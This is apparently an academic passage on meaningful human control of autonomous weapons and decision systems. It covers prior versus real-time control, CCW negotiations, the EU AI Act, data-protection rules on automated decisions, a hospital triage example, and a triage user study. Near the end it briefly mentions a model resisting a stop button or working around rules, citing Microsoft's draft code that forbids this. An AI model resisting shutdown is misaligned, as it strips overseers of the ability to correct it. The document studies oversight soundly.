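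His reading also seems to conflict with an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which a commander knows that her weapon cannot obey the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They hold that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it serves her reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. If only normative reasons count, it is hard to see how the weapon could satisfy the condition, yet the commander is clearly to blame.

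Veluwenkamp suggests using tracking only to describe how a system ought to behave, and tracing alone to determine who is responsible for it. Many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that moral reasons are the same for everybody. If a bed would save a life, that is a reason for the doctor, the designer and the hospital manager alike, so the machine's response to it doesn't show which of them was in control. Relying on tracing explains why the guilty commander is responsible, since she understood the weapon and her own position. It also means that the doctor's responsibility depends less on whether the afternoon's decisions matched her values than on what she understood about the machine at seven in the morning.

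### Wood's defence of control in advance

Wood makes the fullest argument that prior control can be enough. He accepts that weapons must be under meaningful human control but denies that this requires a human to supervise each attack. He calls definitions that demand such supervision "bans in disguise". Such definitions would rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades and that hardly anyone objects to, as well as defensive software that has to react faster than people can. They could even rule out weapons with no autonomy, because someone who fires a shell that scatters many warheads cannot foresee what each will hit. Wood also notes that an "attack" in international law can be a large concerted effort as well as a single strike.

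The point about existing weapons is strong. The word "disguise" is less fair since, as he acknowledges, the groups he has in mind also call openly for a ban.

Instead of supervision, Wood relies on Sean Welsh's distinction between the policy loop, where people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the firing loop, where the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be only in the policy loop, provided they can foresee how a change in the rules would change what the weapon does.

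Wood's most everyday example is an office thermostat. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it heats and cools the room without further input from him or any information about his reasons. Later he has a smarter thermostat, which adjusts the room to how warm he feels. One day he is expecting a colleague whose medical condition makes a cold room dangerous. Because Wood is wearing a thick sweater, the thermostat turns the heating down, and the colleague suffers. Wood adds that he may be able to change the setting only early in the morning, which puts him in almost the same position as the doctor. He maintains that the thermostat was under his control the whole time and that he neglected an obligation, perhaps just because he forgot.

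Wood uses the example of a grenade to make a similar point about risk. Enemies are firing from a building, and a soldier cannot shoot back effectively, so he throws a grenade inside. He wants to hit only the enemies, but he knows civilians may be there too. If a civilian dies, Wood says, the soldier still controlled his weapon. Someone who chooses a risky tool does not control the outcome, and nearly everything people do is risky to some degree.

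Wood uses these cases to contrast systems that extend a user's will with systems onto which users offload it. A machine extends someone's will if she has decided what she wants, knows the machine well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and sends it to do that. An analyst offloads his will if, for example, he trusts targeting software more than himself and approves whatever it recommends. Wood thinks the analyst has no meaningful control, even though he makes every final choice, and that the commander who set good limits and then lost contact has more control than he does.

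The argument depends on several assumptions, most of which Wood states openly:

- **Good faith.** Developers and states are trying to obey the law. Wood says that no rule would help against people who ignore rules.
- **Competence.** Users know what the system can and cannot do, and they set limits to match.
- **No learning in the field.** The system that runs is the system that people tested.
- **No machine agency.** Machines execute processes and never decide anything, so every decision belongs to a human.

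The competence condition matters most, and in practice it is hard to distinguish from the tracing condition. The ban on learning in the field is slightly at odds with his own example, because the smart thermostat may use machine learning to get better at judging how warm he feels. If it learns in his office, it is the kind of system he would not let a soldier launch. Good faith is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a hospital short of nurses can be sincere and still have a strong incentive to believe that its doctors understand the machine.

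Wood presents his view of tracking as opposed to that of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. He points out that no law requires a weapon to respond to moral reasons, and that many simple tools are under control without doing so. But their tracking condition applies to the people and the machine together, so a plain thermostat could arguably satisfy it if an attentive owner turns it up before a sick visitor comes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would disagree with Wood about an owner who forgets, or who has no chance to turn it up once the visitor arrives.

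### The case for a person at each decision

Article 36 wanted human control over every individual attack. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC) made the same demand in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), and their wording, "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", excludes prior control. They argue that weighing harm to civilians against military advantage takes a fresh analysis each time, and that recognising a legitimate target can depend on a tone of voice or the way somebody moves. People do this by applying broad principles and past experience to the situation in front of them, an ability that Human Rights Watch and IHRC doubt anyone could program. They add that empathy sometimes stops people from killing, but only if those people choose whom to target and when to fire. Someone who writes the rules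 in advance, without seeing the people they will apply to, does not have that opportunity to hold back.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, identify three roles for the human and sort the arguments by role.

A human has to catch the machine's failures. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept for the sake of argument that machines will one day make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, but they would still make different ones. Researchers have deliberately fooled image-recognition systems into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which no soldier would do. A lower average error rate therefore does not make the human redundant, because she can stop the errors that the machine cannot detect.

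The human also has to secure accountability. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer two philosophers who think a distant commander can do this. Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious officer will use an autonomous weapon only where she can tell that killing would be permissible, and that she is at fault if she uses it elsewhere. Johannes Himmelreich's definition is that a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she did not. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that the commander must then know that the real situation is relevantly similar to the one she has in mind. They mention the Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon that can circle for up to nine hours in search of enemy radar. In that time, an enemy can drive a mobile radar up to a school. The commander may plead that she could not have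 known, and the engineers, manufacturers and reviewers each have their own excuses. They think making the state pay compensation would not be enough, because it does not condemn a crime as punishing an individual does.

The plea would probably not always succeed. A commander who knew that the weapon circles for nine hours and that radars move was aware of the risk she took, which seems to make her reckless. The plea is much stronger if the weapon mistook a school bus for something nobody would have predicted. Unpredictable errors of this kind are therefore the more serious threat to accountability, and good limits do least to prevent them.

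The third job of human control is to keep moral decisions with moral agents. Burri compares a lethal robot to a lion, which does not disrespect its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that checking whether someone is a lawful target is different from deciding that he should die. They cite Robert Sparrow, who finds it profoundly disrespectful that nobody makes that decision when a machine attacks. Wood would say that a soldier who sends a weapon against every armoured vehicle in a grid square has decided on all of them. The main question is whether deciding about everyone of a certain kind counts as deciding about each of them. If it does not, Sparrow's objection also applies to much of ordinary war, since artillery crews rarely know whom they are shelling. The objection is stronger in a hospital, where patients can normally expect a clinician to look at them before turning them away.

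### The Dutch position

Amoroso and Tamburrini reserve their sharpest criticism for the Dutch government, which had adopted a view close to Wood's years before he published it. In 2015 the government asked two advisory bodies, one on international affairs (AIV) and one on international law (CAVV), about autonomous weapons. Their report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), distinguished a narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and engages a target, from a wider loop that includes the planning beforehand. According to the report, an autonomous weapon leaves people out of the narrow loop but only acts on rules that humans defined, because people have chosen the type of target, the area and the duration. It places the real decision to use force earlier, when a commander activates the weapon, and says she must know how likely the weapon is to misread its sensors or hit a false target.

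The Dutch government agreed that people remain in the wider loop even though they can no longer intervene. GroenLinks, a green party, objected in parliament that people should at least be on the loop, able to supervise the weapon and intervene. The government answered that autonomous weapons are under meaningful human control if people use them responsibly. It distinguished these from fully autonomous weapons, which it rejected.

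Amoroso and Tamburrini grant that this may work for a target that planners already know about and can locate on a map. They think it is largely useless for targets that turn up during the mission. The state still owes civilians a duty of care, but none of its people can fulfil it once the weapon is in the air. They complain that the Dutch approach leaves weapons with "unrestrained autonomy after deployment". Taken literally, that is unfair, because the advisers wanted limits on target, time and area. But the Dutch position sets no maximum for those limits. It allows a weapon to operate for one hour over an empty grid square or nine hours over a populated district, as long as a commander thinks the risk acceptable. Their earlier paper, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, quotes the Red Cross as saying that the wider loop does not adequately capture the human control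 that the law of war requires.

### Changed circumstances and forgotten reasons

Wood, who defends prior control, responds to the moving radar example by saying that circumstances can change even between the firing of a bullet and its impact, yet nobody concludes that riflemen lack control. In his view, people have to take more precautions as the distance in time and space grows, but no distance removes control by itself.

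This seems right, but it concedes more than Wood suggests. Precautions depend on forecasts, and forecasts get worse with time. A rifleman's information about the scene is a second old when the bullet lands. After eight hours, the commander of a circling weapon is relying on information that may have nothing to do with what is below it. On Himmelreich's definition, she controls the outcome only while the scene stays relevantly similar, and she cannot tell when it stops being so. There may be no sharp point at which she loses control, but she will lose it if the mission is long enough and the place busy enough. The bed machine is an intermediate case. Nobody in a hospital is trying to make conditions unpredictable, but the doctor's answers were meant for an ordinary day, and a bus crash could fill the wards by the afternoon.

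Reasons that the user never thought of are a harder problem, because more frequent forecasts would not help. Wood replies that such a user is like the forgetful thermostat owner, who had control and used it badly. That works if the owner could have remembered, and he could, because he knew about the colleague's condition and about the visit. He can reproach himself for not putting them together. The reply works less well for a consideration that no sensible person would have listed at seven in the morning. Suppose a patient turns out to be the only carer of a disabled child who is waiting alone at home. A doctor at the bedside would hear about this and could take it into account. The machine has no place to record it, and the doctor who instructed it can hardly be negligent for not imagining it.

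Defenders of prior control can reply in two ways. One is to keep the machine away from surprising cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that a self-driving car that cannot deal with cyclists may still be under control on a road without any. The other is to move the duty earlier. Van den Hoven has argued that a pilot should check, before entering a cockpit, whether its systems will let him do what he ought to do, and that designers must make such a check possible. A doctor could have a similar duty to ask what information the machine leaves out. She might never think of the disabled child, but she could realise that the machine uses no information about a patient's family. If she starts it anyway, she is answerable for using a tool with that defect, but the man's bed has still gone to someone else because nobody asked a question that any nurse would have asked.

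### Controlling the tool or the outcome

Wood accepts an odd result of his distinction between controlling a tool and controlling its outcomes. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful human control of the gun but exercises it with gross negligence. Otherwise, whether the person had control would depend on the wind.

Most campaigners for meaningful human control would reply that this makes such control too easy to have. Article 36 asked that those responsible for an attack know enough about the target and its surroundings, and the blind shooter knows nothing about either. The objection has some merit, because if a negligent shooter passes the test, the test cannot also protect civilians, and another rule will have to do that. Wood agrees, and says that a controlled weapon may still be unlawful to use because its effects are too hard to limit.

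He is more persuasive on responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves mention someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She has no control over how it lands, but she cannot blame the coin, because she chose to decide that way. The blind shooter is also guilty if somebody dies. A person can therefore be responsible for a particular outcome without having control over it.

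But what a person is responsible for depends on what she controlled. The coin-tosser has to justify leaving the matter to chance, but not the result, which she did not choose. The doctor owes the dead man's family an explanation of why she let a machine use a score to place severely ill patients, and why she gave the answers she did. She cannot honestly explain why he in particular should have gone to the ward, because nobody considered that. A family might accept the first explanation and still feel they were owed the second.

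### Approval in name only

Wood uses his contrast between extending and offloading mainly to criticize the obvious way to supply the missing account, which is to have a person approve each case. He argues that when a machine gives its recommendation first, the recommendation frames everything the person thinks afterwards. People tend to trust automated advice too much and to look for evidence that confirms it. Someone who thinks the machine has better judgment will soon approve whatever it recommends.

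Amoroso and Tamburrini largely agree about the danger. They say that the tendency to defer gets worse when a person's only task is to override a machine's choices, and that fast enough weapons would leave supervisors with only an illusion of control. To make supervision more effective, they would design systems to show operators the data and reasons behind each proposed target, and train operators to know the systems' weaknesses. In their earlier paper, they admitted that the neural networks of 2019 mostly could not provide such explanations, and that weapons that cannot provide them are incompatible with proper control.

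Wood argues that the person who programs an autonomous weapon has more control than the person who sets up a target-recommending system, even though both choose parameters and then let the machine or other people carry on. The weapon's user has to think through the whole engagement in advance, knowing that this is the last chance to change anything. With a recommendation system, people become involved only after the machine has produced its recommendation.

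That is partly a prediction about how people behave, and it could be wrong. Knowing that it is her last chance may make a doctor think harder when she chooses the settings in the morning. But she may equally be tired and accept the machine's defaults. She has then offloaded her will before the day has started, and she will get no later chance to take it back. Offloading is a failure to think about the decision, which can happen at any time. Wood has shown that people can lack real control during the task even when they are nominally in charge, which is a good reason not to treat a human signature as proof of control, but he has not shown that they usually exercise real control beforehand.

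### Fitting control to the task

Since both kinds of control can fail, several writers and governments have stopped looking for one level of control that suits every machine. After new advice in AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021), the Dutch foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), wrote to parliament that the control required depends on the situation. Responding to a missile attack on a ship on the open sea requires different restrictions from fighting a chaotic battle in a crowded city. The ministers declined to endorse any particular definition of meaningful human control.

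Amoroso and Tamburrini have worked out such a graded scheme in more detail. They adapt a scale from Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, on which human control decreases from level 1 to level 5:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. The machine suggests several targets and a person chooses one.
3. The machine selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. The machine selects and attacks, while a person watches and can stop it.
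5. The machine selects and attacks according to goals that people set before launch, and nobody is involved afterwards.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions, written as if-then rules based on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. A weapon aimed at people in an empty desert might operate at level 3, so that somebody can check whether a target is wounded or surrendering. The ability to learn, to swarm or to circle for hours favours levels 1 and 2. Level 5, which is prior control alone, is acceptable only if the time and area are so limited that each targeting decision can be reliably traced to a human.

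That exception brings Amoroso and Tamburrini closer to Wood than either side's rhetoric suggests, but the British Brimstone missile shows where they still differ. In one mode, an operator marks out a box on the ground and the missile searches it for targets. The missile cannot circle, so the operator has to be fairly sure that the box contains a target. Wood could call this a clear case of an extended will. Amoroso and Tamburrini call it borderline and would not allow it, because the missile seems to choose the target. They point out that the Royal Air Force found an early version, which had only this mode, incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and in 2007 urgently asked for a way for a human to pick the target by laser. This shows that a military user with good reason to trust the missile still wanted more human control, though it doesn't prove that the operator lacked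 control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini put the defensive anti-missile systems Phalanx, Israel's Iron Dome and the German MANTIS at level 4 when they are used against incoming shells and missiles. Judged by their own three jobs, the veto seems to contribute less to this verdict than one might think. AIV and CAVV had noted in 2015 that the crew of such a system may have no time to prevent a wrong engagement, though they can shut it down afterwards, so the veto guards mainly against a second mistake. The system is acceptable because it shoots at objects. Destroying a shell in flight is not a decision about anyone's life, and a shell has no special circumstances that the crew might have overlooked. Wood is right that prior control matters most here. Keeping the veto is still sensible, since the crew is there anyway and a malfunctioning gun can go on firing. The verdict would change if the system could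 also hit aircraft with people in them. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite the Patriot system's attacks on friendly forces as a tragic example of the effects of excessive trust in automation.

In the hospital triage case, the bed machine has some advantages over any weapon. It works in an orderly place, no enemy is trying to deceive it, and its fixed rule makes it predictable. But every decision is about a person, and a wrong one can be fatal. Most of these decisions could also wait a minute or two, so the need for speed that excuses the anti-missile system doesn't apply. The way the doctor uses it, the machine operates at level 5 for a whole day. That is too much by Amoroso and Tamburrini's standards, because nobody can notice a wrongly entered symptom or a fact that the form has no room for.

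The graded approach does not require her to decide all sixty cases herself, though. A hospital could let the machine place patients when their symptoms alone determine the placement and a suitable bed is free. The machine would send a case to a doctor if the value scores changed the placement indicated by the symptoms, or if two patients needed the last bed. In the worked example, the nurse would get her ward bed automatically, but a doctor would first review the case of the librarian, who was sent home because of the scores. A doctor would also review the case of the severely ill man of 50. Under the 2025 rule, doctors would probably receive a lot of cases, and a doctor with too many to review may start approving them unread. The hospital could reduce the number by using cut-offs like those of the 2021 rule.

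On a night when no doctor can take the returned cases, the hospital has only prior control, but it can strengthen that control. It could have the doctor set her instructions for two hours at a time instead of a whole day. Before she confirms them, it could show her a dozen invented patients and where each would go, including the severely ill man whom her answers would send to the ward. She could then change an answer, so that the machine's decisions would track her reasons better, or keep it, knowing what she would be answerable for.

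## What law and official policy require, and at what moment

Laws and official policies differ in when they require a person to take part. The weapons texts mostly accept a human who acts beforehand, the European Union's AI Act requires one who can step in while the system runs, and data-protection law often gives people a right to human intervention afterwards. For example, a commander who sets limits on a weapon, launches it and then loses contact with it could satisfy every measure of human control in a recent United Nations draft on autonomous weapons, but a hospital that ran the AI system that manages its beds the same way would struggle to comply with European law.

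### What people can settle before launch

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of governmental experts worked on a draft of possible rules. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of a weapon comply with international law. Under the draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator set the parameters of its targets. Setting limits therefore does not exempt a weapon from the rules, but it can go a long way towards satisfying them. The draft lists five measures that states should take, and people could carry out all five in advance:

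| Measure in the draft | How people could meet it before launch |
|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations | A commander and a lawyer assess the mission while planning it |
| Effects that those responsible can anticipate and control | They limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements |
| Mission parameters that the system cannot significantly change without a human | Engineers lock the parameters and disable learning in the field |
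| Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself | They set a timer |
| A defined perimeter, and only military objects as targets | They program both |

The "and/or" in the fourth measure matters most because it allows a timer to satisfy the measure. If the measure had required that somebody be able to deactivate the weapon, it would have ruled out any weapon that nobody can reach after launch.

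A separate clause would have prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires, which would have limited how far ahead they can decide. A nine-hour flight over a city could formally meet all five measures and still break this rule.

In May 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control earlier. Varella (2025) recorded their answers for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that direct control is not always necessary, and Germany expected people to exercise most control before the weapon selects a target. France added that the operator must be able to monitor the weapon's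 reliability during deployment, and that some situations call for more direct control, such as switching the weapon off where feasible. Austria wanted control during both development and engagement.

Human Rights Watch came closest to rejecting prior control. Its delegate said that the value of preset parameters depends on how far in advance they are set, and that control should take place "at the time of attack, not long before". Her reason was proportionality, as in the organization's 2016 paper with IHRC. She also disagreed with the common view that remote places need less control. Ireland, for example, had suggested that a weapon on the open sea might require less direct control than one in a city. She replied that weapons spread and people misuse them, so the available level of control should determine where a weapon may operate.

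Even the supporters of "judgement and control" disagreed about what the two words mean. South Africa defined control as direct engagement with the weapon throughout targeting, and judgement as the higher-level decision about when and how to use it. Australia included testing the weapon and setting its parameters in control, and defined judgement as the commander's decision to use it. A commander who sets limits and then loses contact has exercised only judgement by South Africa's definitions, but both judgement and control by Australia's. South Korea asked for a footnote explaining the term.

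### The 2026 report and the review conference

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its human operator. Hours before the adoption, in den Bosch stated the group's understanding of this definition for the record, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. He distinguished between attacking a particular formation that the planners have identified and letting the system determine what to attack within a category of targets. Only a system that chooses within a category clearly falls under the definition. Wood's soldier, who sends a weapon against every armoured vehicle in a grid square, is therefore using an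 autonomous weapon, but he might not be if he had spotted one column of tanks and sent the weapon after it.

The final report has weaker requirements than the drafts. The South Korean magazine 한겨레21, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), compared it with the June 2026 draft and found several safeguards missing. These included the limit on how many engagements a weapon may carry out autonomously, the rule that a weapon's targets and mission parameters may not change substantially without a human, and the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. All three are limits on prior control, and none requires a person to watch the weapon. Without them, the report requires less care from people who give instructions in advance, and it adds no requirements for anyone during the attack.

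Israel had argued against the word "anticipate". It said the law requires only reasonable efforts to assess the expected harm with the information available before an attack, since unexpected things often happen in battle. The United States considered the clause redundant. Austria replied that the clause had long been in the draft without objection and only reflected existing law. Austria seems right about the law, because the clause demanded anticipation only "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). A commander who had made the reasonable efforts Israel described would not have violated the clause.

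The experts also changed the central phrase from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". At the start of the final session, Bonnie Docherty had urged states to link "human" to both nouns (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). According to 한겨레21, Portugal, Pakistan and others feared that the new order would allow a machine to exercise the control. Turkey stated for the record that the text does not require constant direct human control, and that a weapon may carry out functions within mission parameters that a human authorised beforehand. At a later meeting, Russia said that states should choose the forms of control themselves (UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

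In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to make advance instructions safer by restoring an earlier restriction that limited targets to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects are lawful targets only while somebody uses them for military purposes. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians again when the weapon strikes hours later, whereas a tank is much more likely still to be a military objective. The restriction deals with part of the problem of changed circumstances without requiring anyone to stay in contact with the weapon, but it doesn't prevent the weapon from mistaking a bulldozer for a tank or hitting people nearby. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

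EJIL: Talk! points out that in networked weapons, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and a third component may attack, and that these roles can change with the circumstances. It may then be impossible to determine in advance which components will form the weapon system. Anyone who sets limits for such a network needs to know that the limits will hold whichever components work together.

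According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The convention's review conference in November did not agree to negotiate one. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), it extended the talks for two years to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. For now, no treaty specifies when a human must control an autonomous weapon, but the general law of war still binds commanders.

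### The American standard

The United States wants a different standard. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a US paper for the UN experts, explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon.

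The paper distinguishes judgment over the use of force from control of the weapon. An operator may control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise hardly any judgment if he just presses a button by reflex whenever it recommends a strike. Conversely, a machine may serve a person's intentions better by taking control away from him. The paper cites an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. The example is fair but easy, because practically every pilot wants to avoid the ground. A commander's intentions are much less certain when a weapon is choosing among vehicles.

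Writing the rules can count as human judgment under this standard. The paper describes the directive as deliberately permitting weapons that are programmed to make targeting "decisions". The paper mentions a weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, which it compares to artillery fire on an area, and sensors that respond only to signals typical of military equipment. Rules alone do not satisfy the directive, which also requires realistic testing, operator training, and senior officials' review of new uses of autonomy before development and again before fielding.

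Pentagon policy also addresses circumstances that change after an attack is authorised. If states agree a ceasefire after a commander has authorised an attack, the attack may be "unintended", according to the paper, even though it hits an authorised target. The directive therefore requires that a weapon complete its engagement within a time that fits the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further input from an operator. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023, it kept this rule and the phrase about appropriate judgment. The rule puts a time limit on advance authorisations, which Devitt's list of contents for a directive lacked. However, if an authorisation lasts an hour and a ceasefire is agreed ten minutes after launch, the time limit would not prevent an attack during the remaining fifty minutes.

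The American standard's weakness is that it sets no minimum for "appropriate." Just Security recommends that states specify who exercises judgment, where and when. The directive sets out a good deal of procedure, but it doesn't say how much time may pass between a commander's judgment and the weapon firing.

### A person who can step in

The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. For civilian systems it classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and avoid trusting it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

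Before selling the system, the provider builds in some oversight measures and identifies others for the organisation using it to carry out. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These measures exist to let somebody intervene later, and rules written in advance, even good ones, would not satisfy Article 14 on their own.

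Article 14 also does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It makes an exception for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, where in most cases at least two people must verify a match before anybody acts on it. With other systems, an overseer can let the machine work and intervene when needed. The Act lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk, so the bed machine could well fall under Article 14. The doctor who sees no decisions until evening would not be an adequate overseer, though a duty nurse with a screen and the authority to overrule the machine might be. It is less clear how closely the nurse would have to watch, because the Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk.

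These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including triage and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, which can include medical devices.

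According to the Act's twelfth recital, the term "AI system" should not cover systems that only execute rules defined solely by people. The 2025 triage rule adds up marks and compares the total with two cut-offs, so a hospital could argue that it is ordinary software and that Article 14 does not apply. The more completely people determine a machine's decisions in advance, the less likely the Act is to require anyone to oversee it. Excluding fixed rules from the definition of AI makes some sense because they are easier to predict, but a patient is no better off being turned away by a crude rule than by a neural network.

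### A loan refused overnight

Data-protection law covers automated decisions whether or not AI makes them. Suppose a bank manager writes two rules for online loans. The machine must refuse anyone whose debts would take more than 40 percent of their income, and anyone who has been in their job for less than two years. A radiographer with small debts applies, but she changed hospitals eight months ago. The machine refuses her within a second, and nobody at the bank knows she applied.

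If she lives in the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on her. The refusal is significant enough, because the GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The bank might argue that the decision was not solely automated, since the manager had decided to refuse everyone with less than two years in their job and the machine only applied that rule.

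Under EU data-protection law, writing the rule that a system applies would probably not count as human involvement in its decisions. The EU data-protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions require meaningful oversight of the decision by somebody with the authority and competence to change it. A manager who can change the rule for refusing applications, but has no chance to change a particular refusal, would probably not meet that requirement. The guidelines also treat speeding fines based purely on camera evidence as automated decisions, although people set the speed limit. If writing a rule counted as involvement, hardly any decision would be solely automated, because people choose or approve the rules of almost every such system.

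The bank may still be allowed to decide this way, because Article 22 permits solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The bank would have to show that it needs a machine to decide, which is easier with thousands of applications a night than with twenty. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the radiographer obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the refusal.

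In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording suggests that the involvement must be in the individual refusal, so the manager's rules would probably not count here either. Guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, supports this reading, though it was written under the earlier law. Its examples of automated decisions include an online loan decision and a recruitment test with pre-programmed criteria. Under the guidance, human reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have real power to depart from it. The Act lets ministers define meaningful involvement by regulation, so they could change whether the manager's rules count.

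The two laws differ mainly in what happens next. If the British bank uses no specially protected data, such as health information, it no longer needs one of the three EU exceptions. It can refuse the radiographer automatically if it has an ordinary legal basis for using her data, but it must then tell her about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under both laws, the manager's written rules are lawful instructions to the machine, but they do not replace the human intervention that the applicant can request.

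A reviewer who only checks that eight months is less than two years will give the radiographer the same answer again. If he can ask why the rule exists, he may learn that the manager was worried about unstable employment, and see that a radiographer who changed hospitals without a break has a stable career. The manager left out this kind of fact when she wrote the rule. The review can take it into account, but only if the applicant knows about her right to a review and uses it.

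This remedy works much better for loans than for hospital beds. If the bank reverses its refusal after two days, the radiographer has lost only that time. A severely ill patient whom the machine sends to the ward may not survive that long, and may be too ill to contest the decision. Both laws are stricter about decisions that use health data, as this one does. A hospital would generally need the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis in a substantial public interest before it could leave the decision to the machine alone.

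### Stopping a model in the middle of a task

Microsoft wants both written rules for AI models and a person who can interrupt them. In October 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He thinks an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, The Next Web reported in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026). A company that gave a model careful instructions but could not stop it afterwards would not meet that standard.

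Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. When Microsoft published the draft in September 2026, it had not yet used it in training. A revised version is due to guide development from 2027.

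The code is a form of prior control, but one of its instructions is to let people control the model in real time later. This combination seems sensible, because a stop button is of little use if the model resists it, and somebody must still notice that something is wrong even if the model accepts shutdown. Stopping a model is also easier for people than approving every step. In the hospital, a stop button would let the doctor halt the machine that allots beds after hearing about a bus crash. It would not help the severely ill man of 50 unless somebody noticed his case in time, and somebody would still have to allot the beds after the machine stopped.

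## How health professionals responded to a machine following their stated values

Someone who can stop a machine will do so only if she is paying attention and regards its decisions as her concern. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, the first study to present prior control to practitioners, seven health professionals watched a machine triage patients according to values they had stated beforehand. All seven found this uncomfortable. They did not feel responsible for the machine's decisions, even though some said it had followed their values.

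### The task and the three designs

The researchers built a computer simulation of an emergency unit during a pandemic. The screen showed the waiting patients, a plan of the hospital, and a running count of occupied beds, recoveries and deaths. Participants could see each patient's age, profession, marital status, symptoms and general fitness. Each patient had to go to intensive care, to the ward, or home without care. Patients got worse while they waited, so slow decisions could also harm them. The researchers arranged the arrivals so that patients would compete for the last bed.

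Each participant first triaged 16 patients alone and then did a round of 16 new patients with each of three machines, always in this order:

| Design | What the machine did | What the person could do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Showed the chances of survival under each kind of care and recommended one | Decided every case |
| Divided-work | Proposed which patients each of them should take, and placed its own | Decided the remaining cases and could change the split |
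| Pre-instructed | Placed every patient after a fixed wait | Watched and could ask for explanations, but could not overrule |

Before the divided-work round, participants answered the four questions behind the scoring rule. Both the divided-work machine and the pre-instructed machine applied this rule. The advice machine used the choices of ten non-experts rather than participants' answers. The non-experts had said where they would send each patient if there were enough beds for everyone, and the machine recommended their most popular choice that still had room.

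The sessions took place in November 2020. Each had one participant and one interviewer and lasted about two hours. Four participants had done triage as volunteers, for example with the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. The participants thought aloud during the task, filled in questionnaires after each round with a machine, and compared the designs in an interview at the end. The questionnaires mainly gave the interviewer something to ask about. On average, participants rated the realism of both the task and its pressures at about 76 out of 100, although two thought patients arrived too fast.

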